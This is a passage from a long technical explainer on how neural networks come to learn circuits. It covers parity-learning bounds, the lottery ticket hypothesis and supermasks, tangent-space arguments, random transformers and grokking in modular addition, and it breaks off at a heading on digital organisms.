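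Edelman and colleagues turn this into a rule with four quantities. For a network with *r* weights, trained for *T* steps with gradients accurate to τ, suppose

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · (number of ways to choose *k* positions from *n*)

Then, for at least one parity, the whole training run is independent of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting past this limit requires a bigger network, more steps or more accurate gradients, unless a small chance of success is acceptable. For a fixed *k*, the right-hand side grows as n^k.

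The limit matters little for three bits out of 50, but it soon becomes severe as the problem grows. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000. For at least one of these choices, a network with a billion weights, trained for a million steps on gradients accurate to one part in a thousand, would have a more than 99 per cent chance of learning nothing.

This limit applies to all three explanations of how circuits form. A network is unlikely to start with a lucky fragment unless it has enough weights. A random walk has to find the right set using the same inaccurate averages. The evolutionary explanation could avoid this limit, but only if the data changed so that simpler parts were rewarded, as in the composite tasks discussed later.

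Other kinds of algorithm can do much better. In principle, about 20 random examples are usually enough to identify three hidden bits among 50, since each example rules out about half of the remaining sets. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can also treat the examples as linear equations modulo 2 and solve for the hidden set efficiently. The limit does not apply to this method because it works with individual examples. The limit doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers, as a reader noted in a comment on the forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*.

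The result allows the errors in the gradient to be as unhelpful as possible, but real noise is random. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) removes this weakness for standard networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights. With ordinary random noise added to the gradients, the number of steps needed for any meaningful fall in the loss grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits. This holds for any fixed parity, even though the network can represent it. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent could make some progress on parities, but with an unusual activation function and whole numbers as starting weights. The choice of initialisation can therefore help in a way that a lucky draw of normally distributed weights would not.

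Gradient methods can come close to the lower bound, so it can't be raised much further. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can match the bound's order, n^k.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows how a wider network can learn from less accurate gradients, and a narrower one can make up for its size with more accurate gradients. At one extreme, the network has a small group of neurons for every possible set of k − 1 positions, so it doesn't rely on luck to include a useful set. Each group computes the product of its set. If a set contains all but one of the hidden bits, its gradient points clearly to the missing one, so a single round of moderately accurate gradients is enough to identify the answer. With 50 inputs and four hidden bits, this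 takes 19,600 groups of four neurons. At the other extreme, one neuron that reads all the inputs is enough, provided the gradient is accurate enough to detect its tiny Fourier gap.

### Width as many parallel draws

Five of the six researchers who studied parity with unlimited data later studied it with scarce data, training a network repeatedly on the same *m* examples. More training can't average away the error of a fixed data set, so it won't reveal a neuron's Fourier gap if that gap is much smaller than 1/√m. Only a neuron that happens to have an unusually large gap can find the hidden bits, and a wider network is more likely to contain one.

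Edelman and colleagues increased the differences between neurons with sparse initialisation. Each neuron starts with *s* randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the others set to 0, though training can change all of them. If the *s* inputs include all *k* hidden bits, the neuron's vote includes far fewer irrelevant inputs and its gap is much larger.

If there are 201 inputs and four hidden bits, and each neuron starts with 21 inputs, about one neuron in 11,000 covers all four hidden bits. By the formula for the gap, such a neuron needs roughly a thousand times fewer examples than one that reads all 201 inputs. In a network of 50,000 neurons, the chance that no neuron covers all four is about 1 per cent.

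A neuron can also start with fewer inputs than there are hidden bits. If it starts with two inputs, both are hidden bits about once in 3,350 draws, leaving only two missing. This is close to the circuit fragment that the lottery-ticket account describes, but it is useless alone because two of the four hidden bits carry no information about the label. If all the neuron's other weights are exactly zero, the population gradient towards the missing bits is also zero. For their proof, Edelman and colleagues therefore gave every other input a tiny positive weight.

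The theorems, all for even *k*, give the following trade-offs. They omit factors that depend only on *k*.

| Inputs per neuron at the start | Width needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of all *n* | Independent of *n* | About n^(k+1) |
| A fixed number, well above *k* | About n^k | About n², times log *n* |
| *s*, fewer than *k* | About n^s | About n^(k−s−1) |

The result in the last row guarantees less than the other two. It shows that some subnetwork approximately computes the parity after one step of gradient descent, but not that continued training would select that subnetwork.

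Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks on problems with three or four hidden bits among 50 to 300. The networks ranged in width from 10 to 100,000 neurons, and the data sets ranged in size from 100 to a million examples. They trained 50 networks at each setting and counted a run as a success if its test error fell to 10 per cent or less within 100,000 steps.

Wider networks succeeded with smaller data sets. At some data-set sizes, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent as width increased. Extra width never reduced the success rate by more than chance would explain, and wider networks also needed fewer training steps. Width helped with both ordinary dense starting weights and sparse ones, although the proofs cover only sparse ones. Sparse starting weights made larger problems solvable. Starting with two inputs per neuron worked best, but Edelman and colleagues do not fully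 understand why.

For some widths, the results fit the simple picture less well. Adding data first made the networks succeed, then fail, then succeed again. The amounts of data at which these changes occurred depended on the amount of weight decay, and Edelman and colleagues offer no explanation.

A difference in the training data probably explains why width helps here but 3 million neurons brought no proportional speed-up in the earlier finding. With a constant supply of new examples, an average neuron's gap eventually stands out from the noise, so a luckier neuron saves only some time. With a fixed data set, the average neuron's gap may never stand out, and whether the network learns at all can depend on one lucky neuron. Dense starting weights also make neurons more alike, because each neuron gives every hidden bit some share in its vote.

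Edelman and colleagues also found that wide, sparsely initialised networks tended to do better on a benchmark of 16 real tabular data sets, especially with only a small part of the training data. In some cases these networks beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. The researchers did not look inside the networks in these experiments, so the results can't show whether lucky neurons were responsible.

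Edelman and colleagues looked for winning lottery tickets in a network trained on parity. The network had 100 neurons, each starting with two inputs, and had to find five hidden bits among 50. By chance, about one neuron should start with two hidden bits as inputs and about 18 with one. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their starting values and retrained the neurons on different random examples. The test error was poor at first but fell quickly. When they instead gave the five neurons new random starting weights, most of the resulting networks did not improve in this way. The advantage therefore came from the original starting weights and persisted despite different training noise, as the lottery-ticket account predicts. The five neurons did not form a working circuit at the start, but their starting weights made it easier for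 gradient descent to build one.

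## Pruned image classifiers and the meaning of a lottery ticket

The parity experiment that returned five neurons to their starting weights used a method from research on making image classifiers smaller. Engineers could already prune a trained network, deleting over 90 per cent of its weights, without losing accuracy. But when they trained the pruned network from new random weights, it did worse than the large one. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the pruned network trains well if each remaining weight is reset to the value it had before the large network was trained.

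### Train, prune, reset, retrain

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Reset every remaining weight to its starting value.
5. Train the small network.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle many times, deleting about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 21.1 per cent of the weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 per cent left, it was over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. Even with 3.6 per cent left, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it did about as well as the full network.

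When Frankle and Carbin kept the same 21 per cent of connections but drew new random starting weights, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called a subnetwork with its original starting weights a winning ticket.

A ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did. This comparison is somewhat biased, because pruning by size favours weights that have grown, but it doesn't support the idea that a ticket's weights start close to their trained values.

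### A hypothesis and a conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that could match the full network's accuracy in no more steps if trained alone. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD picks out and trains such a subnetwork when it trains the full network. They suggested that this could explain why large networks are easier to train, since they have more subnetworks that might be winning tickets.

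The lottery ticket hypothesis is about what some of a network's weights could do if the rest were deleted. An induction circuit grows inside a full network, where all the other weights also affect the output and the gradient, so Nanda's explanation needs the conjecture.

The pruning procedure also selects the ticket using the trained weights, so it can't show that those weights stood out before training. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, pointed out in the comments on John Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) that the ticket's weights may end up with different values when they train alone, so its success doesn't necessarily show what those weights did in the full network. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) cites a finding that a retrained ticket ends up in the same low-loss region as the pruned network it came from. This weakens Filan's objection but doesn't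 show that SGD singled out the ticket.

### Rewinding to a point after the start

Frankle and Carbin found that the procedure failed on two deeper networks at the usual learning rate, but worked better when the rate was lower or rose gradually at first.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, then tested several standard image classifiers, including two trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they reset the remaining weights to their starting values, the pruned networks did no better than networks with randomly chosen connections or new starting weights. The pruned networks performed as well as the full ones when they instead reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, a method called rewinding.

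| Network | Dataset | Accuracy lost when reset to the start (percentage points) | Share of training after which rewinding works |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.1 | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 3.5% |

After 500 steps, or 0.8 per cent of training, ResNet-20's weights reflect their random initial values, the gradient and the sampling noise, and any of these could have made the subnetwork trainable. Frankle and colleagues therefore write that the term "winning ticket" is "no longer appropriate" for a rewound network.

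To study the role of noise, they made two copies of an untrained network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. They then averaged the copies' weights in various proportions. For every network except LeNet, some of these averages did no better than random guessing, so the copies had ended up in separate low-loss regions. When they made the copies after the first 3 per cent of ResNet-20's training, the averages were about as accurate as the copies. Early noise therefore influences which solution a network reaches. This doesn't establish the random-walk account's claim that a network needs noise to find a good solution, because separately trained networks were about equally accurate.

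The most heavily pruned networks matched the full network only when different data orders led them to the same region. This may be because the pruning suits one solution, and early noise can send the retrained network towards another. If so, their failure when trained from the initial weights doesn't prove that those weights lack useful fragments. But the failure does remove the main evidence that larger networks contain trainable tickets from the start.

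### Masks on untrained weights

Other researchers looked for subnetworks that needed no training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, first examined why Frankle and Carbin's tickets worked. New starting weights did nearly as well as the originals if each had the same sign as the weight it replaced, even when all the weights in a layer had the same size. Setting the deleted weights to zero also helped, apparently because most of them had already been moving towards zero during training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that "masking is training", where a mask specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero.

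They then applied masks to networks with untrained weights. A random network gets about 10 per cent of MNIST digits right. Keeping only the weights that would have become large in training raised this to nearly 40 per cent. Keeping only those that would also have had the same sign after training raised it to about 80 per cent, and replacing the remaining weights with constants of the same sign raised it to 86 per cent.

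In a further experiment, SGD trained the mask while the weights stayed at their random values. It did this by adjusting each weight's probability of being kept. The masked network reached 95 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and with some refinements 98 per cent, about the same as ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues call a mask that works on untrained weights a supermask.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did this on ImageNet. They gave every weight a score, used only the 30 per cent with the highest scores in each layer, and let SGD adjust the scores. In a random network with 69 million weights, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million that classified 73.3 per cent of the images correctly. ResNet-34, a standard network, reached the same accuracy with 21.8 million trained weights.

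The number of possible masks makes the result less mysterious. There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30 per cent of 69 million weights. A mask can therefore hold about 61 million bits of information, and SGD used the training images to choose it.

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes Filan's suggestion for connecting supermasks to the conjecture. Researchers could find one subnetwork by training and pruning, and another by searching for a mask on the untrained weights. If the two were almost identical, this would be strong evidence that SGD picks out subnetworks that already work.

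### Proofs that the subnetworks exist

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved that a wide enough random network with twice as many layers contains a good approximation of any given smaller network with bounded weights. They approximate each weight of the smaller network by finding a path through two random layers whose weights multiply to about the right number, then deleting the alternative paths.

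Later proofs need much less extra width because they add several paths together. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so some subset is likely to have a sum very close to any moderate target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to attention. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only as a product, so two random matrices can approximate that product after pruning. The value and output matrices work in the same way. The result also covers transformers without normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors between computations.

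A sufficiently wide random transformer of this kind therefore contains an induction circuit, in the sense that deleting the right weights would produce one. But the theorem applies to every target, so the same transformer also contains circuits that copy the wrong token. The theorem therefore can't explain why training produces the useful circuit.

The proofs also do not give an efficient way to find the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every dataset, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. This is a worst-case result, so SGD might still succeed on ordinary data.

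### Pruning as a search

Wentworth objects to treating these subnetworks as ready-made parts. Suppose a random image classifier contains a subnetwork that recognises dogs once everything else has been deleted. Before the deletion, its neurons also receive input from the rest of the network, so they don't respond to dogs, and SGD doesn't strengthen them for recognising dogs. Pruning changes what the neurons compute, so the search for the right mask built much of the detector.

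In the comments, Wentworth gives the extreme example of a network in which every pair of neurons has many connections, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting some of these connections could produce almost any total strength between any two neurons, and hence almost any circuit of that size. Yet it would be odd to call the original network useful.

Some replies accept this point about pruning but question how much SGD needs at the start. Wentworth had said that the lottery-ticket picture requires a neuron that already detects dogs reliably. Abram Demski replied that a weighted sum of several neurons would be enough, because gradient descent could easily find it. Vaniver noted that each connection belongs to many possible subcircuits, and that the gradient reflects its combined contribution to the good and the bad ones.

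The formula for the gradient makes the requirement exact. If the loss is half the average squared error, the downhill push on a weight θ_i is

−∂L/∂θ_i = E[(y − f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θ_i]

Here f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct output, and E is the average over the data. The push is non-zero whenever the effect of changing the weight correlates with the remaining error, even if no neuron detects any feature. The parity networks learned from such a correlation.

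Wentworth's objection is therefore strong against the idea that SGD finds a complete subnetwork and amplifies it, but weaker against Nanda's version, in which the initial weights contain only slightly useful directions.

### The tangent-space alternative

Wentworth proposes a different set of lottery tickets. If training changes the weights by only a small amount Δθ, the output is approximately

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f(x, θ₀)/∂θ

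where θ₀ stands for the initial weights. The functions that this formula can produce with different values of Δθ make up what he calls the parameter tangent space. In his account, these functions are the tickets, and SGD picks one that fits the data. He based this on research finding that the weights of very large networks move little in training, so that the linear approximation works well.

This does explain how a random start can determine what is easy to learn without containing a finished detector. But the derivatives in the formula stay at their initial values, while mutually dependent parts grow quickly because each changes the derivative of the other. In the two-factor product that starts at a = b = 0.01, the linear approximation is

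ab ≈ 0.0001 + 0.01Δa + 0.01Δb

Under gradient flow, the approximate product needs about 3,500 time units to reach one half. The true product needs 4.6.

The linear approximation also rules out phase changes. It makes the usual losses convex, or bowl-shaped, and under gradient flow on a convex surface the loss never starts falling faster. A long plateau before a sudden drop in the training loss is therefore a sign that a network has left the linear regime, unless the training method caused the drop, for example through a change in the learning rate.

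The averaging experiment by Frankle and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For most of their networks, some mixtures of two good solutions did no better than guessing. On a convex loss surface, a mixture can't have a higher loss than the worse of the two solutions.

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing this directly by finding the best solution within the tangent space and comparing it with the trained network. Another commenter, interstice, replied that researchers had done this for infinitely wide networks. The linear versions did worse, though not by much, and the problems were mostly fairly easy. They also could not explain how networks learn new features, because each of their neurons computes the same function throughout training. A comment on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes the gap as substantial even for plain fully connected networks. These are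 brief forum remarks, but they agree with the argument from phase changes. The tangent space describes the start of a circuit's formation well, but describes it poorly once the parts begin to strengthen each other.

### What a random transformer can already do

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested untrained transformers without deleting any weights. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers at their random values. Gradient descent could change only the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input and the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions.

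A two-layer random transformer with vectors of length 1,024 perfectly solved a version of the item-label task with up to 30 pairs. Its heads showed the attention pattern of an induction circuit, although their own weights had never changed.

The ability depended on the learned input vectors. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, accuracy was 17.7 per cent, so a weighted sum of the random network's final features was not enough. Training only the input vectors gave 100 per cent. The learned vectors direct the computation into a small part of the network's vector space where the random weights happen to do something useful. Choosing these vectors is a search, as choosing a mask is, but ordinary gradient descent can do it successfully.

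The random transformer had to be wide to succeed. With vectors of length 16, it got only 7.5 per cent right, though a fully trained transformer of that size reached just 12 per cent. The wide version's median accuracy over ten random starts was 100 per cent, so its success did not depend on a rare starting point. The result supports a weak form of the lottery-ticket account, in which a wide network has so much random material that some of it is almost certain to be usable.

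Random layers were much worse at storing arbitrary facts. A smaller random transformer memorised 4.5 per cent of the entries in a random table of values, compared with 80.5 per cent for a fully trained one. A random table has no rule like "find the earlier copy and read the next token", which needs only a small part of the vector space.

### Neurons that outgrow their neighbours

The conjecture also needs a mechanism that makes some weights grow more than others. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) derives one for networks with a single hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes.

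Each neuron has a vector of incoming weights and a vector of outgoing weights. From small starting values, the incoming vector first turns towards a direction that helps with the task. Let *a* be the length of the incoming vector multiplied by the length of the outgoing one, which measures the neuron's influence on the output. Once the neuron is roughly aligned, and while the loss is still high, *a* grows approximately as

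a ∝ e^(c·t·cos δ)

Here δ is the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and their target direction, and *c* is the same for all neurons with that target. Suppose two neurons start with equal influence, and cos δ stays at 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. By the time the first neuron's influence has grown a thousandfold, the second's has grown only a hundredfold.

The leading neurons then reduce the error, which shrinks the gradient for the rest. Most of the others stay small, and pruning can remove them. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the signs of weights matter more than their sizes, since the signs largely determine a vector's direction.

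Pinson tested the theory by training a network with 250 neurons on 200 small greyscale photographs. With very small starting weights, a neuron's initial angle predicted its final influence well, and its angle by step 500, before the loss had dropped, predicted it very well. With starting weights of a more usual size, the initial plateau disappeared and the exponential growth was less clear, but the angles early in training were still somewhat predictive.

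Even then, the initial weights don't fully determine the outcome. Some groups of neurons learn much later than others, and the target directions can change once the loss begins to fall. A ticket picked too early may leave out neurons the network will need.

Pinson's result supports a modest version of the conjecture, that SGD favours neurons that start in good directions. Those neurons need not form a working subnetwork at the start, and the other neurons may lose out only because the favoured ones solve the task first, as seemed to happen with the attention heads in the image-labelling task.

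The theory doesn't yet cover a circuit like induction, in which two heads depend on each other. In Pinson's network, each neuron connects the input directly to the output, so it can reduce the loss without needing a neuron in another layer. The neurons compete with others that could perform the same function.

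## Modular addition: chance discovery or steady growth

Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how a small transformer adds two numbers. Because they knew what the finished circuit computes, they could measure how much of it had formed at each point in training and test directly whether it had grown steadily or appeared by chance.

### Memorising first, generalising later

The task is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Every training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data.

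Within about 1,400 epochs the network had memorised its training pairs, but it still did badly on the 70 per cent of pairs held out of training. Its answers to both sets then changed little for thousands of epochs. At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and others first reported this late jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

Grokking occurs only under certain conditions. When trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away, and when trained on 20 per cent or less, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking also needed some pressure towards simpler solutions, which weight decay supplied. Without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs and did not go on to generalise.

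Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorising comes first because it doesn't need several parts to work together, so its gradients are strong from the start. But memorising takes more total weight with every extra training pair, while a general rule takes the same amount for any number of pairs. Once there are enough pairs, the rule needs less weight than memorising, so weight decay favours it. Networks with more data learned the rule without a memorising stage, so memorising is not a stepping stone of the kind the evolutionary account describes.

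### Numbers as angles

The general rule turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Modulo 7, for example, one step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. A full turn changes nothing, so the result is the angle of 2, and the rule needs no separate step for wrapping round.

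The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle in its embedding, the table of vectors that represent the input tokens. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together and combine them according to the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

and a similar one for the sine. In the example, this gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. Finally, the output matrix gives each candidate answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle for 5 + 4 − c. The score is highest when that angle is zero.

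| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers the peak is much less distinct. The network can use any of 56 frequencies, where frequency *k* means that each number turns *k* times as far. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one about 0.01. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they kept only these five in its output, its loss on unseen pairs fell by 70 per cent.

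### A random walk among perfect solutions

Before this analysis, Beren Millidge proposed in *Grokking Grokking* (2022) that networks grok by chance, an idea he described as mostly speculative. A network with far more weights than it needs has infinitely many settings with zero training loss, and if there are enough weights, these settings form one connected surface. Training reaches the surface at a more or less random point, where the network has almost certainly just memorised. The true gradient there is zero, so only the sampling noise of SGD still moves the weights. They drift along the surface until, perhaps much later, they reach a region where the network generalises. Weight decay would make this happen sooner if the weights in such regions are small.

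Chance plays a larger role here than in the random-walk explanation of induction circuits, where the gradient takes over once a circuit is half-formed. On Millidge's surface the training loss is already zero, so noise has to move the weights all the way to the region that generalises. This explanation gives no reason why the weights would then stay there, as the later post *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) acknowledges.

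### Excluded and restricted loss

If the network found the general circuit by wandering at random, one would expect the circuit to be absent until shortly before the jump. Test loss, the loss on unseen pairs, can't show whether this happened, because the memorised answers may hide a circuit that is already there. Nanda and colleagues therefore used Fourier transforms to split the network's output scores into waves, and defined two further measures.

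Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the waves the general circuit produces at the key frequencies. It falls as that circuit improves, even while memorised answers spoil the network's actual predictions. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing the key ones has little effect on a network that relies on memorisation. Excluded loss rises when the network starts using the general circuit for pairs it had already memorised.

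| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls with training loss | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network had thus been building the circuit steadily for about 8,000 epochs before its test loss dropped. As in the parity networks, the loss curve stayed flat during this progress. The drop came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with predictions for unseen pairs.

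The key frequencies were identified from the finished network. Even a random walk gets closer, on average, to wherever it ends up, so gradual progress towards a known end point is weaker evidence than it looks. But Nanda and colleagues also calculated excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and took the largest value at each moment, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. The curves were broadly similar. Four more networks with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) also went through the three phases in the same order.

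### Training without sampling noise

The strongest evidence against the random walk is that each step used every training pair, so no sampling noise pushed the weights along Millidge's surface. The only remaining noise was rounding error, which can cause sudden spikes in the loss. Some researchers had linked such spikes to grokking, but many of the one-layer networks grokked without them.

This refutes the claims that this network needed sampling noise to find the general circuit and that it made no progress until it found that circuit by chance. The first result also counts against the original form of the random-walk account, since the run had no sampling noise and so noise can't have assembled a half-formed circuit.

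Weaker versions of the random-walk explanation are still possible. *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* argues that SGD noise pushes weights, on average, towards flatter parts of the loss surface, and that networks generalise better there. If so, noise might speed up grokking in ordinary small-batch training. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, models grokking as Brownian motion, the jittery movement of particles in a fluid. Such models may describe noisy training well, but noise isn't necessary for grokking if networks also grok without it.

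### A drift towards smaller weights

Without noise, something else has to move the weights once the training loss is close to zero, and the two-factor product shows how weight decay can do it. Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss. The earlier run from a = 1 and b = 0 ended at such a point, where a² + b² is 2.24. With a small decay rate λ, the weights then move slowly along the curve towards a = b = 1, where a² + b² is only 2. The difference a² − b² shrinks as e^(−2λt), so this takes time of order 1/λ.

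*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) proves that the same two stages occur for a wide class of losses when the weight decay λ is very small. The weights first move as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift slowly within this set in the direction that reduces their total size. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) proves a similar result for zero-loss solutions in the limit of tiny learning rates and weight decay.

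In the transformer, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, on top of the gradient's effect. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, so the network probably didn't build the general circuit. With weight decay, a partial circuit is useful even though the training loss is already low, because it partly replaces memorisation and lets other weights shrink.

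### Different seeds, different frequencies

Even without noise, luck could still play a part because the initial weights are random. All five networks finished memorising after about 1,400 epochs, but they generalised at different times and with different frequencies. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

The task doesn't favor any frequency over another. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a nonzero *k* modulo 113 only reorders the numbers from 0 to 112, and it turns frequency 1 into frequency *k*. The choice must therefore come from the initial weights or from which pairs are in the training set. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. Many of them would work well, so the seed can determine which circuit forms without determining whether one forms.

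Eric Michaud, who also studied grokking, found a possible trace of the winning circuit in an untrained network. After training, the embedding vectors lie roughly on a circle when projected onto the right directions. Michaud projected the untrained embedding onto the main directions of the trained one and still saw something like a circle. Nanda took this as some evidence that training had strengthened directions that were useful by luck.

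The observation is weaker evidence than it seems. An embedding of 113 random vectors, each with 128 entries, contains a faint circle for every one of the 56 frequencies. Along the right pair of directions, slightly more than half of the variation follows the circle. If training strengthens a frequency along the directions it already had, Michaud's method would find a circle whichever frequencies the trained network used. The observation suggests that training built on structure already in the embedding, but doesn't show that the frequencies the network ended up using started with an advantage over the others.

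### A race inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed what a head start would consist of. They replaced the transformer with a network with a single layer of neurons, and their experiments used modulus 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every number from 0 to 22. It adds the weights for the two inputs, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer.

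A list of 23 weights is a sum of 11 waves plus a constant. Random initial weights contain all 11 frequencies, but after training each neuron's weights formed an almost perfect wave at a single frequency. For each frequency, let α be the height of the wave in the input weights and β its height in the output weights. Each wave also has a phase, which is how far it is shifted sideways. If the activation function squares its input, it doubles the phase, so the output wave is correctly aligned when its phase is twice that of the input wave. He and colleagues call the difference between the two the misalignment, *D*. While all the weights are small, gradient flow gives

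dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D  and  dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

where *p* is the modulus. Over time *D* shrinks towards zero.

These are the equations of a product of three factors, because the neuron squares its input, which makes a frequency's contribution to the right answer proportional to α²β. Neither wave is useful without the other, and a small early advantage can turn into near-total dominance, as it did with two copies of a three-factor circuit. During this stage each frequency grows independently of the others, and the first to start growing rapidly becomes dominant.

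He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same small height κ, the one with the smallest misalignment eventually dominates. For large *p*, this happens with high probability within a time of about (log p)/(pκ), ignoring smaller factors.

The theorem also assumes that the activation function squares its input, the training set contains every pair, the initial weights are tiny, and training follows gradient flow without weight decay. Because it starts all the frequencies at the same height, it proves only that phase can decide which one wins.

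In simulations, He and colleagues varied the starting height and phase alignment of frequencies and trained for 10,000 steps. Frequencies that started higher and better aligned ended up largest. According to the equations, a frequency that starts a quarter turn out of alignment takes about a fifth longer to take off than a perfectly aligned one. Starting 17 per cent lower causes about the same delay. In ordinary random weights, the heights vary by much more than 17 per cent, so height may often matter more than phase.

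The experiments support the theory more fully for the squaring activation than for ReLU, a more common activation that outputs zero for negative inputs. He and colleagues followed all 11 frequencies in one neuron of a network with the squaring activation, starting from small random weights. On their companion page (2025), the winner is frequency 7, which started with the smallest misalignment and a fairly large height. They also trained a ReLU network of 512 neurons, and every neuron again settled on one frequency. But when they studied how waves grow under ReLU in detail, they started each neuron with only one frequency. That frequency mostly persisted, with some leakage into its multiples, but the run couldn't show which of several would win.

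A few numbers per frequency, all measurable before training, largely predict which frequency a neuron will learn. This is more informative than the companion page's statement that the initial weights entirely determine the trained network, which is true of any training without noise on a fixed data set. This finding is much closer to Nanda's lottery-ticket explanation than the winning tickets found by pruning are, because gradient descent selects the frequency and all the other weights stay in place. Even so, the ticket is only a faint, roughly aligned wave, which is far from a working part.

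The network's success hardly depends on luck. If each of 512 neurons picks one of 11 frequencies at random, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency gets none is negligible. The network could also work without some of them. Guessing gives a loss of 3.14. In 128-neuron networks that He and colleagues built by hand, one frequency reduced the loss to 1.64, two reduced it to 0.60 and four to 0.03. A frequency is therefore useful alone, although the input and output waves that make it up are not, and a network can add frequencies one at a time.

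He and colleagues also trained a network with weight decay on 75 per cent of the pairs, and it grokked. By step 2,200 it had memorised the training pairs, and its neurons already showed a dominant frequency mixed with weaker ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while test accuracy rose. The competition between frequencies had therefore begun during memorisation, though the pairs left out of training disturbed it.

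The theorem doesn't explain why the transformers used so few frequencies. If each neuron's frequency had been set independently, a layer of 512 neurons would have used nearly all 56 frequencies. The five networks each used between three and five, so there must be some further selection between neurons. One likely reason is that all the neurons in a transformer depend on the same embedding, so a frequency that becomes strong there gains an advantage in every neuron at once.

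## Composite skills with and without reward for their simpler parts

In modular addition, a network can add frequencies one at a time because each lowers the loss by itself. An experimenter can test how much these intermediate gains matter by building a hard task from simpler ones, then training with and without a reward for the simpler ones. This is the most direct test of the evolutionary account. Researchers studying biological evolution ran it on self-copying computer programs years before the neural-network versions described below.

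### Digital organisms and the EQU function

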